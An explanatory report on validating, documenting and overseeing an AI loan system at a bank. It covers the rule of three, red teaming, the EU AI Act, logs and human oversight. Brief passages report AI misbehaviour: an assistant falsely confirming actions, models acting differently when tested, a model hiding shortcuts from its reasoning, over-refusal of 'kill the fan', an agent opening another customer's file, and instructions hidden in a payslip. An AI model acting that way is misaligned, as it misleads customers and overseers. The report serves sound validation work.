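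The regulators consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of a system it buys, even if the vendor withholds its code or methods. Even the developer of a language model often cannot explain why a given input produced a particular output. The bank therefore has to get most of its evidence from outcomes analysis, and the quality of its own test cases matters more than it would for a simple statistical formula.

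### How SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, the April 2011 guidance that shaped this practice, with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text is shorter and less demanding. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies now consider it most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under the old guidance. They also dropped detailed passages on checking code, analysing staff overrides of models, and separating validators from developers in the reporting structure.

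The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from SR 26-2, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies say they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and they leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. Conventional statistical scorecards remain in scope. If a product used a language model to read documents and a scorecard to calculate the score, the guidance would presumably cover the scorecard but not the language model, even though an income figure misread by the language model would make the score wrong.

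Critics object to the gap this leaves. An American Banker opinion article accepts that rules for deterministic statistical models fitted language models badly, but criticizes the agencies for removing the old framework without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests these systems. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks are still obliged to face the risks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) is less concerned about the lack of rules because examiners already have some tools. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

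Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe a particular test, which might be obsolete within a year, but a weaker reason to exclude the general principles. Comparing predictions with repayments, or having an outsider look for mistakes, works much the same way whatever technology produced the score. The OCC's November framework for examiners is partly consistent with this view, since it treats some model risk principles as potentially instructive for generative AI and agents. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. Until they settle on firmer guidance, the bank would do well to validate its loan system as if SR 26-2 applied.

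### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the bank defines a serious error as scoring an applicant on the wrong facts, such as another person's payslip or a yearly income read as monthly. It requires such errors to affect fewer than 0.1% of applications. At 40,000 applications a year, that still allows just under 40 errors. Most of the 2% of wrong refusals don't count as serious errors under this definition, because they come from poor judgements about correctly read facts.

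If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent test cases produce no errors is (1 − p)^n. Testers set this equal to 0.05 to find the error rate at which an error-free result would occur only 5% of the time. For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, and statisticians call it the rule of three.

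To show a rate below 0.1%, the bank therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a single serious error. A clean run of 300 cases would put the bound at only 1%, or 400 people a year. When errors do turn up, the bound rises and the number of cases required grows:

| Serious errors found | 95% upper bound after 3,000 cases | People a year at that rate | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
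| 0 | 0.10% | 40 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 63 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 84 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 140 | about 10,500 |

A strict test also rejects good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. To avoid rejecting such systems, the bank has to test more cases and allow a few errors. Before the test starts, it should decide how many errors to allow.

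After the provider fixes the two errors, the bank needs fresh cases to bring the bound back to 0.1%. A clean second run of the same 3,000 cases shows that those two errors are fixed, but the product has now been adjusted to that test. Similarly, 3,000 variations on 100 old applications provide much less evidence than 3,000 different applications, since a system that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the others too.

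Testing a safeguard can take far fewer cases because every case can contain an error, whereas a random sample of 500 approvals would contain about one. If none of the 500 planted income errors from the requirements table reaches payment, the safeguard misses fewer than 0.6% of such errors. At the example's assumed rate of 20 misread incomes a year among automatic approvals, it would miss fewer than one every eight years on average. The test works only if the planted errors resemble those the system makes.

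### Tests by group

An overall result can hide a problem that affects only a few people. If recent immigrants make up 5% of applicants, they account for about 150 of the 3,000 test cases. Even if the test finds no errors in those 150, we can conclude only that the group's error rate is below about 2%, by the rule of three. At 2%, the group's 2,000 applications a year would include 40 errors. The test therefore can't rule out that all 40 errors the bank was prepared to accept across the whole population would fall on recent immigrants.

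To show a rate below 0.1% for this group alone, the bank would need 3,000 applications from its members. A random sample would have to contain 60,000 applications to include that many, more than the bank receives in a year. Deliberately collecting extra cases from the group and reporting its results separately costs much less. A small bank may still have to accept a looser bound for small groups and compensate with closer human review.

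Testers can also compare pairs of applications that are identical except for one personal characteristic, such as the applicant's first name. This helps when the bank does not record ethnicity and so cannot group its old applications by it. Because a language model's output can vary even when the input is the same, the testers should first run identical copies to see how often the decision changes by chance. If 12 decisions in 1,000 change when the name is changed, and 10 in 1,000 change when the applications are identical, the name has little visible effect.

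The system may pass a paired test by treating two identical files equally and still make more mistakes about immigrants, because their real files contain shorter credit histories. The bank therefore needs error rates by group as well as paired tests. New York City already requires a comparison of outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity for automated hiring tools.

### What language models change

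A conventional scorecard always gives the same score for the same numbers, but a language model may misread the same smudged payslip one time in ten. A tester who runs that application once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while a tester who runs it ten times has about a 65% chance of catching it. Repeated runs of one application do not count as independent cases in the rule of three, so they add to the testing work without lowering the upper bound on the failure rate.

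Harmless changes of wording can also cause failures. In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a user asks an assistant to turn off a reading light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan". The assistant refuses the whole request, probably because the model treats "kill" as a sign of malicious intent. A loan applicant who writes that a divorce killed her savings might get the same response, and test cases that bank staff write in tidy prose would not reveal the problem.

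The same researchers found cases in which the assistant confirmed changes it had not made. This is especially serious for the version of the loan system that approves loans by itself, which might tell an applicant that the money is on its way when the payment has failed. Testers have to compare the message with the payment records, because the text alone does not show the error.

Agents add a further problem because errors compound over long sequences of steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, a ten-step task succeeds only about 90% of the time. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience validating such systems for financial institutions, recommends examining the full record of an agent's actions as well as its final answer. For example, a test that checked only the final decision would pass an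 agent that approved the right loan after opening another customer's file.

Test results are also specific to one version of a model. Payzun and colleagues warn that a newer model can score better on benchmarks while changing what it refuses or how reliably it uses tools. The bank's contract already prohibits unannounced updates, so the bank can rerun its most important test cases before accepting a new version.

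### A test plan based on risks

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, offers one way to organise all this. Zhou sorts the failures of language models into six categories and assigns tests to each. The framework comes from the literature and from work on an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform, but most of it transfers easily to lending:

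| Risk | Zhou's test | Possible use on the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with reference answers from experts | Old applications for which officers have recorded the correct income and debts |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the system should refuse or redirect | An applicant asks how to hide a debt |
| Privacy and security | Invented personal details, with attempts to extract them | A tester asks about a fictitious earlier applicant |
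| Bias and unfairness | Paired prompts and comparisons between groups | Identical applications with different first names |
| Instability under change | A fixed set of cases, rerun after every update | Past failures, rerun when the provider changes the model |
| Adversarial misuse | Deliberate attacks, which testers turn into permanent cases | Instructions to the model hidden in a payslip |

Zhou also separates the software into three layers, which helps with diagnosis. The outer layer filters inputs and outputs, the middle one assembles the prompt and finds relevant documents, and the last connects the model to the rest of the application. If the loan system reveals another customer's address, the filter may have failed to block it, or the middle layer may have retrieved the wrong file. Fixing only the filter would not correct a retrieval fault.

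The paper describes failures in the research assistant, such as mixing old and current workflows, but reports no error rates and sets no thresholds. Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations, and there is no evidence yet that teams using it find more faults than other teams. A bank can use the framework to check its test plan for obvious gaps. Zhou also recommends deciding in advance which results block a release, which the bank would have to do for itself in any case.

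### Adversarial testing

An accuracy test estimates how often a system fails on ordinary cases. In adversarial testing, or red teaming, people try to make it fail. NIST separates the two in its ARIA programme for evaluating AI applications. Its "model testing" confirms the capabilities a developer claims, while red teaming looks for harmful outcomes and stress-tests safeguards. A third level, field testing, studies people using the application in roughly normal conditions.

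*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications in the pilot. The scenarios were modest, and one was a meal planner. In September 2026 NIST followed up with a planning manual that sets out the components of such an evaluation.

The rule of three does not apply to attacks. The 3,000 ordinary applications may contain no hidden instructions, so a clean result does not show whether such instructions would work. The share of attacks that fail also means little. If testers try 1,000 hidden instructions and one gets a loan approved, the success rate is 0.1%, which would be tolerable for random misreadings. But an attacker who finds the one that works can put it in every application he sends.

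The bank therefore needs a different pass mark. It might give two skilled testers ten days and full knowledge of the system's design, and refuse release if they get any money paid out. Zhou suggests turning successful attacks into repeatable tests, to catch any later update that brings back an old weakness. If the testers find nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the system may be strong or the testers may be weak. The bank should at least record who tested the system, for how long and with what access.

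### Where test results mislead

The most common difficulty is that test cases differ from real ones. The bank's old applications may be clean scans from branch offices, while new applicants send dark phone photos. Its repayment records cover only people it lent to. Some language models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so a good result may overstate how well they behave in use.

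Even excellent vendor tests may not adequately cover the bank's customers. Suppose the vendor reports a very low error rate on 20,000 applications, of which only 500 came from self-employed people. Even with no errors among those 500, the upper bound on the error rate for self-employed applicants is 0.6%, six times the bank's limit. The bank should ask for results by type of applicant and run its own tests on groups with too few cases. Public benchmarks are even less representative, because they contain neither the bank's documents nor its lending rules. Payzun and colleagues recommend treating them as an input to validation.

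Marking the answers introduces its own errors. If an officer needs ten minutes for each case, 3,000 cases take 500 hours. Many developers instead use another language model as the judge, which is far cheaper. Payzun and colleagues warn that such judges tend to favour long answers and answers from models of the same family, and that several judges can agree on a wrong answer because they share a weakness. If the judge misses one serious error in five, finding none in 3,000 cases puts the upper bound on the serious error rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The bank can estimate how many errors a judge misses by having officers mark a sample independently and adding known errors to that sample.

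Using agents for the validation itself raises a similar problem. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) proposes keeping a conventional automated workflow as a comparison and crediting the agent only for faults the workflow did not report. This comparison is sensible because ordinary scripts might find many of the same faults at lower cost and with less variation. The method also penalises an agent for accepting decoys and counts missing answers as failures.

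A shadow run deals with several of these problems at once. The bank feeds live applications to the new system but keeps deciding them in the old way, so the new system's mistakes harm nobody. At roughly 160 applications a working day, the bank would collect 3,000 cases in about four weeks, including some with bad photographs and unusual wording. Four weeks may still miss seasonal borrowers, and repayments take much longer to observe. The run also cannot show how loan officers will behave when they see a finished draft, because they decide these cases without one.

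## Documentation and logs

After the shadow run, the bank can check about 3,000 decisions at its own pace. Once the system goes live, applicants will ask about individual decisions months later, when the provider may have updated the model and the loan officer may have left. To answer them, the bank needs both documents and logs. Documents describe the system's purpose, design, test results and known limits. Logs record what the system did with each application. If an applicant asks about a decision made in March, the logs can show that she scored 57, and the documents can show how the system normally treats applicants and whether anyone tested the score on people like her.

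The EU AI Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems. According to Recital 71, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, they are needed to check that a system complies and to monitor it after release.

### The technical file

The provider must draw up a technical file before it sells a high-risk system, and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the file has to demonstrate that the system complies and give national authorities and notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify some high-risk products, the information they need to assess compliance. *Article 18* requires the provider to keep the documentation for ten years. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to read the file before the product goes on sale.

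The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents under nine headings. The longest covers how the provider built the system. For the loan product, the provider would name the language model it started from and explain how it adapted that model, what the system optimises for, which trade-offs it accepted and where the training data came from. The provider would also include test logs, with reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Other headings cover accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, the risk management system, changes over the product's life and the plan for monitoring after release.

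A provider can fill in every heading and still write little of use. The annex asks for data cleaning methods, for example, but has no rule on how precise the description must be. Suppose a provider dropped 4,100 of 60,000 old applications because their payslips were illegible. People with poor documents would then be scarce in the training data, and the system might do worse with them. If the provider wrote only that it "cleaned the data by standard methods", an inspector could not tell that it had dropped these applications or why.

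Since July 2026, small and medium-sized providers and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" have been allowed to give the same information in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission has to create and notified bodies must accept. This helps a start-up with no compliance department, but a start-up's loan system can wrongly refuse as many people as a large company's, and an inspector needs the same detail to find out why.

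### What the bank receives

The technical file goes to authorities, and the Act gives the deployer no general right to see it. The bank gets the instructions for use, whose minimum contents appear on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must be clear and complete enough for the bank to interpret the output and use it properly. The two documents overlap, but the instructions contain much less:

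| Subject | Technical file | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Test methods, test data, logs and signed reports | The expected level, the metrics and circumstances known to affect it |
| Groups of people | Accuracy for specific groups | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Relevant information, "when appropriate" |
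| Other companies' models and tools | Which ones the provider used and how it changed them | Not on the list |
| Changes | All relevant changes over the system's life | Changes the provider had planned before its conformity assessment |
| Human oversight | An assessment of the measures needed | The measures themselves |
| Logs | Information on monitoring and control | How to collect, store and interpret them, "where relevant" |

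Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank's inventory may link each use of AI to its owner and its provenance, meaning where the system and its parts came from. A bank cannot record the provenance of another company's model if it does not know the model's name, so it has to ask for the name in the contract, along with the signed test reports and a history of changes.

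The bank also has to write its own documents, because the provider doesn't know its lending rules or its staff. NIST's Playbook, a companion to its risk framework, suggests that an organisation's documentation should cover the business justification, assumptions, alternatives it considered, dependencies on other systems and the names of people to contact. Listing the contacts takes a minute and can save hours if the system fails outside office hours, for example by refusing every applicant.

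### Model cards, system cards and what developers publish

A model card is a short document that describes one model's intended uses, test results (ideally for different groups of people) and known weaknesses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A system card covers the whole product, including filters, tools and memory as well as the model.

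The difference matters to the bank because its provider may have built the product on another company's model. That company's model card might report excellent results in reading documents, but it would not cover the provider's prompt, the program that picks which payslip to use or the formula for the score.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they publish about their models, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data, computing power and the use of models after release were among the least transparent subjects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped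 with the tests it reported. Buyers need this information because a model can do well on questions it has already seen.

The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the fall since then probably comes from changes to the index, since Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, whereas every company in the 2024 edition submitted a report. But some companies became less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

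The total score is a rough guide for a buyer. A bank has little use for figures on a model's water consumption, but it needs a change log and a policy on retiring old versions, which are two of the 100 indicators. It should look up its own supplier's results on those two. It should also check the date of the index. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced.

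Documentation for agents is less complete. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty. Agents for businesses had the largest share of safety entries missing, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. The index found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

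Both projects counted only public information. A developer that publishes nothing may still give a paying customer its test reports in confidence, so the scores understate what a large bank could obtain. They better reflect what a small bank gets, and are closer still to what an applicant or a journalist can find out. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

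### Assurance cases

A technical file can run to hundreds of pages and leave a reader unsure whether the system is good enough. An assurance case arranges the material as an argument. It sets out a claim, the argument for it and the evidence. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, usually under the name "safety case". One for the loan system might begin like this:

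- Claim: the system scores fewer than 0.1% of applications on the wrong facts.
- Argument: a sample of 3,000 real applications contained no such error, and the system now in use is the one that the bank tested.
- Evidence: the marked results of the shadow run, the version number in each log entry and the contract term that forbids unannounced updates.

The layout makes weak points easier to find. A critic could object that a four-week sample contains few seasonal borrowers, or that the officers who marked it missed some errors. If the log has no version number, half of the argument has almost no evidence, even if the tests went well.

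The main danger is that people write the case to defend a decision they have already made. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, found this problem. The people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had largely assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A bank that has already announced a launch date is in a similar position, so it has good reason to give the case to a reviewer whose job is to find gaps.

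Another approach leaves less of the argument to judgement. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) describes a method in which an assessor inspects a specific item, such as a configuration file or a scan report, and scores the matching security control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then convert these scores into a rating, also from 0 to 3, of how feasible each known type of attack remains. Anyone who doubts a result can trace it back to the items the assessor inspected.

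Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source AI projects. When they raised one group of controls to the top score, one project's overall risk index fell from 324 to 266. The worst remaining attack was as feasible as before, because the group did not include the controls that would have blocked it. A prose report could easily have described the same change as a general improvement in security. They also proved mathematically that, under their rules, a stronger control never makes an attack look easier, but the results can still be wrong if the assessor gives a control the wrong score.

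### Automatic logs and how long to keep them

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records should help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and help providers monitor it after release and deployers monitor it in use. The article does not list answering an individual's complaint as a purpose, although the person complaining may have a separate right to an explanation.

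The article sets minimum fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must contain the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. The article has no such list for credit scoring, and *Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that the law gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider might log little more than start times and error codes and argue that this suits the system's purpose. The bank would do better to specify the fields itself, as it did in the requirements table.

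Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the rule for deployers. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, usually for longer than six months.

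A six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for lending. A refused applicant usually complains fairly soon, but a borrower with an unaffordable loan may keep paying for a year before she defaults. If she stops paying in month 14, a log kept for only six months will have been gone for eight. Regulation B, the US federal rule on equal credit opportunity, already generally requires lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the decision. The records need little storage. At an assumed five megabytes per application, a year's 40,000 records take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

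The words "under their control" leave a larger gap. The provider may send every application to a language model hosted by a third company, and that company may hold the only record of which version of the model produced each reply. If the company is neither the provider nor the deployer of the loan system, neither article requires it to keep that record. The bank can ask the provider to copy the version number into its own log with every reply.

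### Kroll's argument about traceability

Joshua Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that even a complete log may not be enough to hold anyone responsible. Accountability means that an identified person or body must explain a system's conduct, can be judged on it and faces consequences. Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the system version, data, settings, people and decisions that produced it. For Kroll, records of a system's mechanical operation serve accountability only when they connect to records of how people built it, for what purpose and why it behaves as it does.

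Suppose a bank requires a score of 60 and refuses an applicant who scores 57. The log shows that the applicant fell below the threshold, but not who chose 60 or why. If the log entry also has a settings number linked to the credit committee's minutes, a reader can find out that the committee raised the threshold from 55 to cut defaults and expected to refuse another 900 people a year. The applicant, a regulator or the bank's board can then dispute that choice with the committee.

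If the committee later decides that the threshold of 60 was a mistake, the bank can also follow the link in the other direction to find everyone who scored between 55 and 59 while that threshold applied.

The EU Act requires documentation of the reasons for key design choices (Annex IV) and logs (Article 12), but it does not clearly connect the two. For credit scoring, it does not require a field linking each log entry to the matching version of the technical file. *Record-keeping* describes how engineers can make this link by using unique identifiers for each dataset and for each run of the process that produced a model.

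Kroll's standard is much easier to meet for a system's threshold and prompt than for its language model. The people who chose the threshold and wrote the prompt can explain their decisions. But if the model tends to score nurses higher than cleaners on the same pay, there may be no decision to trace, because the tendency could come from millions of training documents that nobody selected with lending in mind. The provider can usually document, at most, who chose the training data, who tested for such tendencies and who decided that the results were acceptable.

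### Reconstructing a refusal

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant a €4,000 loan on 3 March. On 3 July, four months later, she complains that she earns more than enough. The complaint handler opens the record, whose contents here are invented:

| Field | What the record contains | What the bank cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2 (the provider moved to 4.3 in April) | Whether a fault that the provider has since fixed affected her |
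| Prompt | The bank's instructions and the text of her application | Whether the bank had told the model to ignore part of her income, such as overtime |
| Retrieved documents | Last year's payslip and the lending rules then in force | Whether the system used the right evidence |
| Tool calls | One query to a credit bureau, and the reply | Whether a wrong fact came from the bureau or from the model |
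| Score | 57 | How close she came |
| Threshold | 60 | Whether 57 was a pass or a fail that day |
| Reviewer | An officer who had the file open for 40 seconds | Whom to ask, and how carefully anyone looked |
| Override | None: the officer signed the draft refusal | Whether the system or the officer had proposed the refusal |

The likely cause is in the third row. She had uploaded two payslips, and the system used the older one, on which her pay was €400 a month lower. When the handler reruns the application with the newer payslip, the score is 63.

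Without the retrieved documents, the handler would see only that the income figure was too low, not whether the model had misread the right payslip or correctly read the wrong one. The provider would fix a misreading by changing the model or the scanner, but a wrong choice of payslip by changing the program that picks documents. The log therefore has to store a copy of the payslip, or a reference to a copy that nobody can overwrite. A file name alone would not identify the original payslip if the upload had since been replaced.

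If the record omits the threshold, the handler could blame the wrong person. Suppose the bank returned the threshold to 55 in May. A handler who compared the applicant's score of 57 with the current threshold would conclude that she had passed and that the officer had refused her against the system's advice. If the override field were missing too, nothing in the record would contradict this.

The same fields can also help the bank find affected applicants who never complained. The handler can search for every application in which the system used an older payslip although a newer one was available. If the search finds 90, the bank has evidence of an incident and a list of people to contact.

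### What agents add

When an AI agent approves loans by itself, the log has to show who acted and with whose permission. Many companies let several programs share one account. If the loan agent and a nightly accounting program both use an account called "lending-service", the payment log shows that the account sent €5,000 but not which program sent it. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, with a version number.

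The bank also has to record who authorized each action and within what limits. A useful entry might show that the head of consumer lending allowed this agent to approve loans of up to €5,000 until 31 December, and that the agent then asked a document-checking agent from another company to verify a payslip. The document checker needs permission to read only one file. If the log omits that limit, investigators cannot tell whether the agent was allowed to open a second customer's file.

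Calls between companies are the hardest to trace. One approval may pass through the bank, the provider, the company that hosts the model, a credit bureau and a payment service. Each keeps its own log, with its own clock and numbering. The usual remedy is a single identifier that travels with the request, so that each company can find its own records of it. This fails if one company drops the identifier or deletes its log after 30 days. Staufer and colleagues found that control over agents is divided in a similar way. When a business assembles its own agent on a platform, the platform's provider cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. For 12 of the 30 agents they studied, they found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

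Morrison Foerster note that the OCC's framework also mentions outside agents that interact with a bank through its own channels. A loan applicant could well use one to fill in the form, and the bank might not notice. Only seven of the agents in the index publish stable identifying details that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its web requests cryptographically, which lets the receiving site confirm where they came from. The signature identifies the product, but the bank would still need to know which customer sent the agent and what she authorised it to do.

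Security specialists see the auditing of AI agents as unfinished work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Frameworks for managing and auditing agents' permissions ranked third in importance. The paper discloses that one co-author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, though the ranking came from the participants.

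### Component inventories and a logging standard

A software bill of materials lists every package in a product and its version number, so a company can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. An AI bill of materials adds the models, the datasets and sometimes the prompts. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets.

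Suppose researchers report that a popular program for reading scanned documents can be made to run an attacker's code. A bank with an up-to-date inventory can search it to find out within minutes whether its loan system contains that program. Without one, it has to ask the provider, which may have to ask its own suppliers. An inventory can also show that two products share a part. Nearly all the agents in the index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so if a bank buys a loan system from one company and a checking tool from another, both may use the same model.

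An inventory's accuracy depends on what suppliers disclose, and training data is among the things developers disclose least about. An inventory can also go out of date without any visible sign, because a company that hosts a model may change it and keep the name. Inventories are still among the easier records to produce, since software can generate much of the list automatically. Huang and colleagues added automatic inventory generation to copies of open-source projects, and the resulting list then counted as evidence under their assessment method.

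Logs have no comparable common format yet. The international standards bodies have been working on one, ISO/IEC 24970, for logging by AI systems. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, proposes a standard record for agents, the Minimal Explanation Packet. Its survey of what should be open to inspection includes an agent's goals, plans, memory, tool inputs and outputs, the policies that applied and the outcome. Under Annex IV, a provider that has no officially recognised standard to follow must describe its own solution in detail. A bank with products from ten providers could then have ten log formats, and its staff would have to learn them all to trace a payment from one system to the next.

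### Privacy and deletion

Every field in an applicant's record makes the decision easier to reconstruct, but most fields contain personal data, such as payslips, debts and perhaps a sentence about a divorce. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act. That law requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can also ask a company to erase their data, except for records that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim.

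Morrison Foerster says a bank may have to govern new kinds of data, including prompts, outputs, logs and embeddings (the strings of numbers a system converts text into for searching). If the bank erases an applicant's file but leaves copies of her payslip in a prompt log and a search index, it has not fully erased her data.

A bank can reduce the conflict by storing the record in two parts. The technical log holds the version, score, threshold, times and a random reference number. A separate store, which few people can open, holds the documents under the same number. When the bank no longer has grounds to keep the documents, it deletes them and keeps the log. It can still count how often version 4.2 refused people, but it can no longer find out which payslip the system used for a particular applicant. The bank has to choose when to delete the documents, and the latest date on which the applicant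 could bring a legal claim is a sensible guide.

### Records that someone can alter

A log is weak evidence if the people or programs it describes can edit it. A loan officer who approved a friend's loan might want to change the reviewer field. An AI agent with broad access could overwrite entries by mistake while cleaning up files. The account that approves loans should therefore be able to add log entries but not change or delete them.

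Software can also expose alterations by calculating a short fingerprint, or hash, from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes the entry for 3 March, that fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. An insider could recalculate them all, so the bank sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party every evening, which prevents anyone at the bank from changing earlier entries unnoticed.

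The fingerprints protect an entry only after the software has written it. If the system recorded the wrong payslip, they preserve the mistake. They also cannot show that an entry was never made. The bank can catch many omissions by comparing totals from separate systems. For example, if the website received 160 applications in a day and the log contains 158, two are missing.

### Reconstruction without reproduction

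The score of 63 in the example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the handler ran the application on the newer version, 4.3, which might have given the applicant 63 even with the old payslip. To isolate the effect of the payslip, the handler has to run the application with each payslip on version 4.2.

Even then, one run with each payslip is not enough, because the output can vary between runs. Small numerical differences between computers can change it even with the model's randomness turned off. The bank could run the original file 20 times on version 4.2. If three of those runs reach 60, the applicant would have had about a 15% chance of passing with the same documents.

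All this depends on the provider still having version 4.2. The ten-year rule in Article 18 covers documents, so a provider could keep the technical file and delete the model it describes. The bank can ask for a contract that gives it access to old versions for as long as it keeps the logs. If the provider refuses, or depends on another company that retires models on its own schedule, the output in the log is the only evidence of what the system did. The bank should therefore store the full output rather than rely on generating it again.

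Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but a complaint handler cannot rely on that text to explain the decision. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop did not show that the model was taking fewer. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

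If the loan system's stated reason for refusing someone is "unstable income", the bank should treat that explanation as a hypothesis. The bank can test it by changing only the income history and seeing whether the score moves over repeated runs. For an agent, the tool calls are better evidence than the reasoning because they show which files it opened and what it sent. Staufer and colleagues found ten agents that offered a detailed trace of actions along with visible reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool traces, which would give a bank the less reliable part of the record without the part it could check.

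## Human review and the power to stop a system

The officer who signed the 3 March refusal had the file open for 40 seconds. The bank counts that signature as a control because a person looked at the draft before it took effect. Human review protects applicants only if officers notice wrong drafts, and none of the main frameworks specifies how often they must do so.

Rules and guidance distinguish between a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves each output before it takes effect, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can step in. Morrison Foerster report that the OCC's framework for examiners describes the person on the loop as having both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A manager who reads a list of automatic approvals the next morning may have the authority but lacks the practical ability, because the money has already gone out.

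The drafting version of the loan system has an officer in the loop, while the version that approves small loans has at most a manager on the loop. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists six forms of oversight in its consultation report of June 2026. A bank can combine them:

| Form | What people do | Possible use on the loan system |
|---|---|---|
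| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | An officer signs each draft |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | A manager watches automatic approvals and takes over unclear cases |
| AI in the loop | Respond to alerts from AI that helps with the monitoring | A second program reports a sudden rise in approvals |
| Human in command | Decide how far the system may act by itself | The credit committee sets the €5,000 limit |
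| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | The head of consumer lending suspends automatic approvals |
| Contestability | Hear appeals | A complaint handler reopens a refusal |

### What the rules require of the design and the staff

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the product. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people whom the bank assigns must be able to:

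- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

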